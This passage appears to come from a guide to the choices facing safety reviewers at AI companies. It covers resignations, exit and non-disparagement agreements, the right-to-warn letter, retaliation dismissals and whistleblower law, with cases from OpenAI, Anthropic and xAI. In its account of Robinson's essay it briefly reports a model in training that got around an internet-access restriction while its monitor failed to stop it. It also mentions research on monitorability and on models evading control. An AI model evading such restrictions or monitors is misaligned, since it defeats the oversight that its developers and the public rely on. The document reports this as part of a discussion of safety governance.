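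Suppose the head of trust and safety at the imaginary video app has lost the argument over the self-harm filter. If she stays, she can read the test logs and object to the next version, but her name will appear on launches she opposed. If she leaves, she can criticise the company more freely, but her knowledge will soon be out of date and the vice president may help choose her successor. She could also threaten to resign, which may win her a concession, but she can carry out the threat only once.

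In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, resigned and left the industry. Another Anthropic researcher, who largely agreed with him about the danger, stayed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, though not fake. He said researchers see the hazards but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

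Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. But he thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed. Whether he or Coxon chose better depends mostly on how much a senior researcher can change from inside the company, and neither of them can easily prove how much that is.

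Staff who stay can sometimes win. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such case, drawing on internal Slack messages. A group has an advantage over a single reviewer because a company can replace one person much more easily than fifty.

### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI on May 14, 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who left at the same time, had led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Three days later, Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote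 that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the team's work over the next four years. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with it.

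OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so the team's share in any one year could be much smaller than 20 percent. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20 units in total, or an average of 5 a year. At an even pace, the team would have received about 4 units by the time Leike left. If OpenAI's total had meanwhile grown to 300 units, 5 units a year would have been less than 2 percent of it. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the 20 units in the last year. Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the share.

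So the low total doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise in those ten months. The repeated refusals are better evidence, because a company that meant to deliver would have had little reason to keep refusing such small requests. A reviewer who gets a similar promise should ask for an amount, a schedule and the name of the person who has to release the resources.

Researchers outside safety also had trouble getting resources at OpenAI. Jerry Tworek, who led the company's work on AI reasoning, left in January 2026 after its leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, according to people close to him quoted in Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. His case weakens the idea that OpenAI singled out safety, but it fits Leike's actual complaint rather well, because both men wanted to do long-term research at a company that was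 concentrating on products.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint note. They reaffirmed their commitment to safety and wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time isn't easy, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman conceded in a separate post that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Neither reply included a figure for the team's computing power, which would have settled the part of the dispute that was easiest to check.

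### David Robinson's argument

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on October 3, 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier (most advanced) models. Few public critics of the company have watched many launches from the same position.

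Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face and a second failure that followed it. OpenAI had tightened its security, but a model in training still got around a restriction on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, as it was designed to do. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes the second failure.

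Robinson then argued that some future failure may be impossible to correct. He quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, as seeing a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If Christiano is right, Robinson argued, companies have to get things nearly right the first time. He said they should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He also wanted a better science of alignment (getting AI to act on human goals and values) before anyone builds much smarter models.

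The argument depends heavily on Christiano's premise. A reader who thinks companies will be able to correct every failure can accept everything Robinson wrote about periodic failures and still prefer trial and error.

Robinson's most original evidence was about staffing. According to Constantin, he wrote of careful safety work that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". At OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown or protecting the financial system from collapse. OpenAI may have had such people without his meeting them, and it could rebut him by naming a few. But he had helped write the company's main safety rules, and such people should have been consulted on that work.

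Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's reason for not staying. "Perhaps I should have stayed and fought", he wrote, but he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they seldom had time even to consider big changes. Hirschman's scheme can hide this obstacle to voice. The next launch took up the hours Robinson would have needed to object, so nobody at OpenAI had to forbid it. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the company.

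Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to. He said OpenAI was also strengthening the security of its research systems, using more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, which supported his claim about holding back models. All the measures he listed were controls on models, and he didn't address Robinson's point about staffing.

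The journalist Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, found Robinson fairly reliable because Robinson had joined OpenAI sceptical of both the hype and the fear about AI, and had changed his mind only after seeing the work. Marshall also thought it hard to spend three years at a company without absorbing many of its assumptions. Robinson was neither a programmer nor a data scientist, so his account deserves more weight on how OpenAI prepared and documented its launches than on how likely a catastrophe is.

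### OpenAI's exit agreements

Leike could have paid heavily for speaking. OpenAI gave its staff part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. In the spring of 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed what employees had to sign when they left, and how it threatened equity that had already vested. The agreement worked as follows:

1. OpenAI gave the departing employee a release to sign, sometimes with only seven days to decide.
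2. The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. The employee could not criticise OpenAI, even by repeating public information, and could not reveal that the clause existed.
3. If the employee refused to sign, the company's documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity.
4. An employee who signed and later broke the terms could also lose the equity. OpenAI could exclude former staff from its organised share sales too, and because it was a private company, they had almost no other way to turn their equity into money.

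Because the clause was secret, the public also couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI had no complaint or had signed away the right to make one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he believed he would lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. When Leike published his criticism a month later, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, assumed that Leike had given up millions of dollars.

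Altman wrote on May 18, a day after Piper's first article, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision embarrassing and said he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading every clause, as executives often do, but his signature weakens the excuse that he didn't know. It is only partly reassuring that OpenAI never used the power, because the threat could have worked without being carried out.

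Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's employee agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to a whistleblower's reward. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports to the agency, so such terms could be illegal even if never enforced. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed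 non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

Other companies used milder versions of these clauses. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained them. That October, it committed in its safety framework not to let non-disparagement clauses stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses existed. The right to disclose a clause is particularly useful because it means outsiders can find out who has signed one.

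For someone leaving OpenAI now, confidentiality is probably the main restriction. Robinson could publish a harsh essay about the company's culture, but former staff still can't freely publish its internal documents. OpenAI also enforces its rules on information. The week Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information (discussed below). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Former employees can do little to change this if they are allowed to share their opinions but not the evidence for them.

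Reviewers who receive exit papers should find out what happens to their vested equity if they don't sign, whether the clause restricting criticism also binds the company, and whether the agreement clearly allows them to report to regulators. It's worth asking a lawyer before the deadline, and asking the company for more time if it has allowed only a week.

### The right to warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees, which suggests that current staff thought even asking for protection was risky.

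The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies for four commitments:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- Employees can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
- The company will support open criticism by current and former staff, provided they protect trade secrets.
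- It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first request when the letter appeared. A company can also grant the second and third fairly easily. The fourth is much harder, because someone has to decide when the other channels have failed. If that is left to the employee, one mistaken person could publish a dangerous technique or a valuable secret, but a company could delay disclosure indefinitely by promising more meetings. The independent organisation in the second request could make that decision instead, after reading the material and judging the concern before anything was published.

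After the dismissals in October 2026, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he thought the public needed to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step, 凤凰网 reported. Companies can currently use the same words to describe a warning and a leak of trade secrets.

### Where leavers go

Leike moved to Anthropic within two weeks to continue the same kind of research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic that August, and Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on model policy, joined in January 2026. Reviewers who go to a rival keep a salary and a place inside a leading laboratory. But the move can make their public warnings less credible, because criticism of the old employer helps the new one.

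Some people who leave set up their own organisations. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI may develop. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and thought he could "be more effective externally", according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. He left on good terms, and OpenAI offered to support his work. He later founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

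Christiano's career shows that leaving need not be permanent. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a research centre, whose evaluation team later became METR. In 2024, he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and by autumn 2026 he sat on OpenAI's board. He returned with much more authority than most safety staff have, after several years when he could build expertise and a reputation outside the company.

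Trust and safety staff more often take a similar job elsewhere. Yoel Roth resigned as Twitter's head of trust and safety in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, and later led trust and safety at Match Group, which owns Tinder. Others leave the field. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" and the pressure to set aside what matters most. Tech Brew (2026) reported that he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan for advertising in ChatGPT, which she said holds an unprecedented "archive of human candor".

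These people are not a fair sample of those who leave. Journalists find them because they wrote letters, had senior posts or worked at famous companies. Coxon and Tworek weren't safety reviewers. A reviewer who quietly moves to a bank, or who leaves because of a long commute, doesn't appear in a list of safety resignations. As with launch disputes that end quietly, outsiders can't tell whether people who left silently were content, indifferent or afraid.

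An engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 gave a much warmer account in *Reflections on OpenAI*. He felt lucky to have helped launch Codex. He also wrote that the company had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in one year, which put him in the top 30 percent by length of service after only a year. He described some teams as "sprinting flat-out all the time". Since a contented former employee and a critical one both describe constant sprinting, the description is probably accurate, whatever they think of its effect on safety.

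The sample also has too few critics from before May 2024, because OpenAI's exit terms kept many former employees from speaking publicly.

### Money and self-promotion

Many readers are cynical about public resignations. After Robinson's essay appeared, commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, joked that he had earned enough from AI to say what he liked about it. One proposed that every such letter should state how much stock the writer owned and had sold. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

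But wealth mainly explains when people speak and, as some of Robinson's defenders replied, doesn't make what they say false. They added that people without money can't afford to speak, and that charges of hypocrisy would silence even more of them. If they are right, we hear too little from contractors, junior moderators and employees whose visas depend on their jobs.

Owning stock can also make a former employee's criticism more credible, since they lose money if it frightens investors or invites regulation. Kokotajlo is the strongest counterexample to cynicism about critics' motives, because he refused to sign the exit agreement even though he expected that to cost him most of his family's wealth.

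The suspicion of self-promotion is harder to dismiss. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but wrote that "the decision to speak out is mine alone". People who found institutes need donors, and an alarming warning can attract them. Some sceptics also suspect that frightening statements help the companies by making their products seem powerful. Coxon rejected this idea, denying that his posts were a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, which is consistent with either a wish to warn the public or a wish for attention.

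Requiring people who resign to disclose their stock and their next job would help readers judge their motives. But it's usually more useful to ask whether anyone could check their claims. OpenAI could publish how much computing power Leike's team received, or how many people with experience in aviation or nuclear safety it employs. Nobody can check in the same way whether a culture is "broken", so the speaker's motives and experience matter more for that claim.

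### What the departures changed

| Departure | What followed | Did the departure cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | OpenAI withdrew the non-disparagement clause and the threat to equity | Probably in part, together with Vox's articles and the public reaction |
| Leike and Sutskever, May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team and, within two weeks, its board formed a safety committee | Very likely for the team; the committee may have had other causes |
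| Brundage, October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the AGI readiness team | Probably, though the company may already have wanted to close it |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Hubinger publicly agreed with him, and Anthropic promised that month to give outside evaluators employee-like access | Yes for Hubinger's statement; the summer's security incidents explain the promise at least as well |
| Robinson, October 2026 | OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on November 16 | Unlikely, because Altman had already promised such access in September |

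OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit terms is the clearest improvement, and it protected people who left later rather than users. It was also an easy concession because the company didn't have to delay any product. People who left seem to have had much less influence on launches, though executives may have privately heeded a warning.

Two of the departures also left OpenAI with fewer safety staff working together. Rosie Campbell resigned after nearly three and a half years, citing Brundage's exit and the end of the team they had worked on, Futurism reported. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that resignations had reduced the company's AGI safety researchers from about 30 to about 16. Hirschman predicted this effect, and it is a serious argument against leaving, even for someone who is right about the danger.

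Before leaving, a reviewer who has decided to resign can list their unresolved objections in the company's own records, with the tests behind each, and ask a named executive to answer in writing. They can also press for a successor and introduce that person to colleagues who share their concerns. Keeping the documents inside the company breaks no confidentiality rule and gives the next reviewer a record to work from.

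## Being dismissed: retaliation claims and legal protection

Most employees in the United States work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. A technology company can therefore lawfully dismiss a reviewer because an executive finds them annoying, or because they were wrong about the last three launches, even if the dismissal is unfair and bad for safety. The dismissal is unlawful retaliation only if the company dismisses them for something the law protects, such as reporting a crime.

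### What a retaliation claim must show

A reviewer who sues for retaliation generally has to prove three things:

1. They made a protected report, which means that they told someone the law recognises about a problem the law recognises.
2. The employer punished them, for example by dismissing or demoting them.
3. The report helped to cause the punishment, even once the court has considered the employer's stated reason.

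Cause is usually the hardest part to prove, because few managers write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining. Suppose the head of trust and safety at the imaginary video app sends a memo on March 1 warning that the app breaks a child protection law. On March 20, the company dismisses her for emailing test logs to her private account. If she never sent the logs, the stated reason is a pretext. If she did send them, but five colleagues who did the same got only a reminder, the reason is true but probably still a pretext, meaning it isn't why she lost her job. But if the company also dismissed the last two people who sent logs home, the stated reason is probably the real one, even if the vice president is glad to see her go.

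In many American employment cases, the employee has to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. But in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), California's supreme court held that employees who sue under the state's general whistleblower statute need only show that their report was probably a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A company can therefore lose even if the employee did commit the misconduct it cites, for instance because it would normally have given a warning.

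### Korbak, Wang and Balesni at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff (cited in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the incident from outside the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

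A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. The table combines the letter with what each of them wrote on social media.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher recalls hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules for the investigation |
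| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had senior support, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

Balesni's outside work was on monitorability, the ability to catch a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out before acting. He wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can follow. The three also denied leaking information about Astra's design to The Information, a technology news outlet, and said the article had undermined their work. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

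OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

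If OpenAI is right, the three accounts in the table leave out important facts, but the company has not told the public what they are. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no reason more specific than a breach of trust. There are respectable motives for saying so little, since employers often keep personnel matters private and a detailed explanation might reveal sensitive information. Neither would stop OpenAI from giving the researchers its reasons privately in writing, but Korbak said it gave him nothing in writing.

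Korbak's answer isn't conclusive either, because someone whose job includes sharing information can still share too much. Wang's answer is the easiest to check, because her requests to remove the access and her message to the executive should be in OpenAI's records, timestamped.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 31 that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. They also wanted the company to keep its pause on models until independent oversight exists. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it included METR among the embedded assessors it announced in November.

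### Devin Kim at xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and later led research tooling for its chatbot, Grok. On June 9, 2026, he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he claims that he "repeatedly complained" about safety and that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was to present on the subject to the company's leaders. His lawyers wrote that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction.

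The most specific claims concern Grok Code 1, a model for programmers. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Ba tried to avoid safety testing required in the European Union and would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse. Kim had planned his presentation for the week of September 15. The complaint alleges that Ba ended Kim's role at a meeting before then, without a clear explanation.

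Kim doesn't blame Musk. He says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored Musk's instructions. This account helps Kim by making him look like an employee carrying out company policy rather than a dissident. But xAI could reply that it had no reason to punish someone for demanding the safety testing its own head wanted. That reply would be incomplete, because an employer can be responsible for a manager who acts against its policy.

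xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment in June, so the public coverage contains only Kim's side. No court had yet tested his claims. He filed them three days before SpaceX's planned stock market launch, when bad publicity could hurt the company most, and shortly after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, named him its president. A sceptic could see an attempt to gain leverage or attention. But the date of the lawsuit tells us little about the events of the previous September, for which the best evidence would be Kim's draft presentation, the meeting invitation and Ba's messages that week.

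### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister led product policy at OpenAI. The company dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to the launch of ChatGPT's planned adult mode and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which Beiermeister denies. The company also said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

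Beiermeister denies the alleged misconduct, whereas Korbak, Wang and Balesni acknowledge much of the conduct at issue in their dispute, such as talking to METR, and argue that it was allowed. If an investigator found convincing evidence that she had discriminated, her opposition to adult mode wouldn't make the dismissal unlawful unless OpenAI would have treated another executive more leniently.

OpenAI shelved adult mode two months later, which suggests that her objection was reasonable, though it doesn't prove that she was dismissed for opposing the feature. Whether her objection was reasonable matters because whistleblower laws usually protect employees who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they were wrong.

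In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that almost nobody could prove the dismissal from OpenAI was retaliation. They thought this uncertainty was itself a warning to the remaining staff. OpenAI would find it equally hard to disprove retaliation, because the evidence that might do so probably includes another employee's private complaint.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

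| Evidence | Suggests retaliation | Suggests a genuine reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The manager first proposed dismissal soon after learning of the report | The misconduct inquiry began before the report |
| Written reasons | There are none, or they change when somebody questions them | A dated letter names the rule, the act and the evidence |
| Treatment of others | Colleagues who broke the same rule got a warning | The company also dismissed colleagues who had raised no concerns |
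| The rule itself | The company wrote or reinterpreted it afterwards | Staff had received it in writing and acknowledged it |
| The investigation | The executive whom the employee criticised ran it | Someone independent ran it and heard the employee's answer |

The timing of a dismissal can be weak evidence of retaliation when an employee objects often, as a good reviewer may have to. If dismissals unrelated to objections fall on random days, a reviewer who raises one objection a year, on average, has about an 8 percent chance of having raised one in the 30 days before such a dismissal. For a reviewer who averages one a month, the chance is about 63 percent. So a dismissal three weeks after an objection is suspicious if the reviewer seldom objects, but the timing is nearly meaningless if they object every month.

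By his own account, Kim complained repeatedly, so his dismissal would probably have followed a complaint whatever the reason for it. The planned presentation is better evidence of retaliation because it was a single event, although xAI might answer that it had decided to dismiss him before he scheduled the presentation. Beiermeister's case depends on whether the discrimination complaint came before she first opposed adult mode. If it did, the few weeks between her objection and her dismissal would be much weaker evidence of retaliation.

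How OpenAI treated other employees may be the most useful evidence of why it dismissed the three researchers. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of "pacing", Wang's term for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. OpenAI didn't dismiss everyone who held this view. The fairest comparison is with employees who shared similar information with outsiders for other purposes, such as recruiting or selling a product. If OpenAI had only warned them, its explanation for the dismissals would be much less credible.

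In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, in 2024. Its main official reason was that he had leaked information in a brainstorming document shared with outside researchers six months before, according to the commentary *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was a memo he had written about its security. If a witness or a recording confirmed that remark, it would be close to an admission that OpenAI would not have dismissed him for the leak alone. The commentary reports no known denial of the remark, but that is much weaker evidence than confirmation.

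Employees rarely have this evidence when they leave, because most of it is in the company's files. A lawsuit can force the company to hand over emails and let lawyers question executives under oath. An employee who expects to be dismissed and copies the files first could give the company a genuine reason for the dismissal. It is safer for employees to keep a private list of the dates, recipients and subjects of their objections, without any confidential content, and to ask a lawyer what else they may keep.

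### Which objections the law protects

A reviewer can have excellent evidence that the company dismissed them for objecting and still lose a retaliation claim because the objection was not a legally protected report. The table lists the main rules that a reviewer at an AI company might rely on, the last of which is still a bill.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the report has to concern | Who has to receive it |
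|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in general | A violation of state or federal law, or of a local, state or federal regulation | A public body, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| SB 53, California's frontier AI act, in force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to act |
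| The EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | A breach of the AI Act | The company's reporting channel or a public authority, and sometimes the public |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | AI company employees | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Someone inside the company or in government |

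These laws generally don't protect a reviewer whose only objection is that a product isn't good enough. Most other states offer less protection than California. Sayidali and colleagues point out that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception, and that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees.

### Kim under California's general statute

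Section 1102.5 protects a report even if making such reports is part of the employee's job, so a company can't defend itself by arguing that a safety engineer who warned of danger was only doing what it paid them to do. The statute also protects employees whose employer punishes them because it believes they may report something in future. This helps Kim, who says he lost his job before he could give his presentation.

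Kim's claim is difficult because the statute protects reports of broken laws, and an unsafe chatbot isn't necessarily illegal. This is probably why his lawyers wrote that xAI's conduct would lead to unlawful acts, instead of arguing only that it was dangerous. A judge may still ask which law Kim had in mind when he complained, and whether he was reporting a violation or predicting one.

The clearest allegation of lawbreaking in the coverage of the complaint is that Ba tried to avoid a legal duty concerning Grok Code 1, but the duty was European, and section 1102.5 refers to local, state and federal law. Kim may need to connect the same conduct to an American rule, such as one against misleading customers about a product's safety. If he does, and shows that his complaints contributed to the dismissal, xAI will have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. This is harder for an employer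 that gave no clear explanation at the time.

### The OpenAI researchers under SB 53

California passed SB 53 in 2025 partly to protect people who warn about dangers that no other law forbids. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control.

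Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it doesn't have to show a report to an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. These rules address a weakness of ordinary escalation, where the first executive who dislikes an objection can stop it.

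Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, because they studied how models evade control and had investigated a serious incident. Wang may have been one too, since she co-led a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI clearly punished them. But the act doesn't protect a disclosure to METR, because METR is a nonprofit, not a public authority. Their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies can't support a retaliation claim either, because they wrote it after the dismissals.

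Balesni has the best argument of the three because he discussed the loss of monitorability with board members and senior executives, some of whom may have been on the act's list of recipients. He would have to show that he warned them of a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, and that this warning, as distinct from his contact with other companies, contributed to his dismissal. A proposal for an industry agreement might not count as such a warning.

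SB 53 also protects reports that a company has violated the act itself, and this protection may be more useful to a reviewer who hasn't been dismissed. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A reviewer who thinks a launch breaks the framework can therefore tell a manager in writing which commitment the company is breaking and how, without having to argue that 50 people might die.

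Trust and safety staff get much less from the act, because someone who reviews how a chatbot talks to lonely teenagers may not be responsible for critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

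Congress might weaken SB 53's whistleblower rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether it affected those rules would depend on the final wording. Section 1102.5 is less exposed because it applies to every industry.

### Grok Code 1 under the EU rules

Kim's allegation about European testing would fit the EU rules better than California's. Suppose an engineer in a similar position worked in Dublin in October 2026 and reported that a manager was avoiding tests that the AI Act required. The report would concern a breach of the act, and the engineer could make it through the company's internal channel or directly to a public authority.

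The EU's whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the employee what they are doing about it within three months of that. If neither the company nor the authority acts in time, the employee can go public. Employees can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger. These deadlines are long for a launch dispute, since a company could release the model on the day it acknowledges the report.

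The European rule on cause favors employees more than any American rule described here. Once the engineer shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it had other good reasons. The engineer therefore doesn't need direct evidence of the manager's motive, such as an email.

The directive probably doesn't help Kim, because he worked in California and xAI dismissed him almost eleven months before it covered the AI Act. Each EU country applies the directive through its own legislation, so a reviewer in Paris and another in Dublin might have different remedies. Staff who work in Europe for an American company should find out which country's law governs their contract before they report anything.

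### Adult mode under the federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so the amendment had a better chance of reaching a vote. The amendment would also protect contractors.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is the most important part of the bill because it would protect a warning about something that is still legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body that the model was dangerous. It is unclear whether current law would protect this employee at all. The phrase has been in federal whistleblower law for decades, and courts haven't interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

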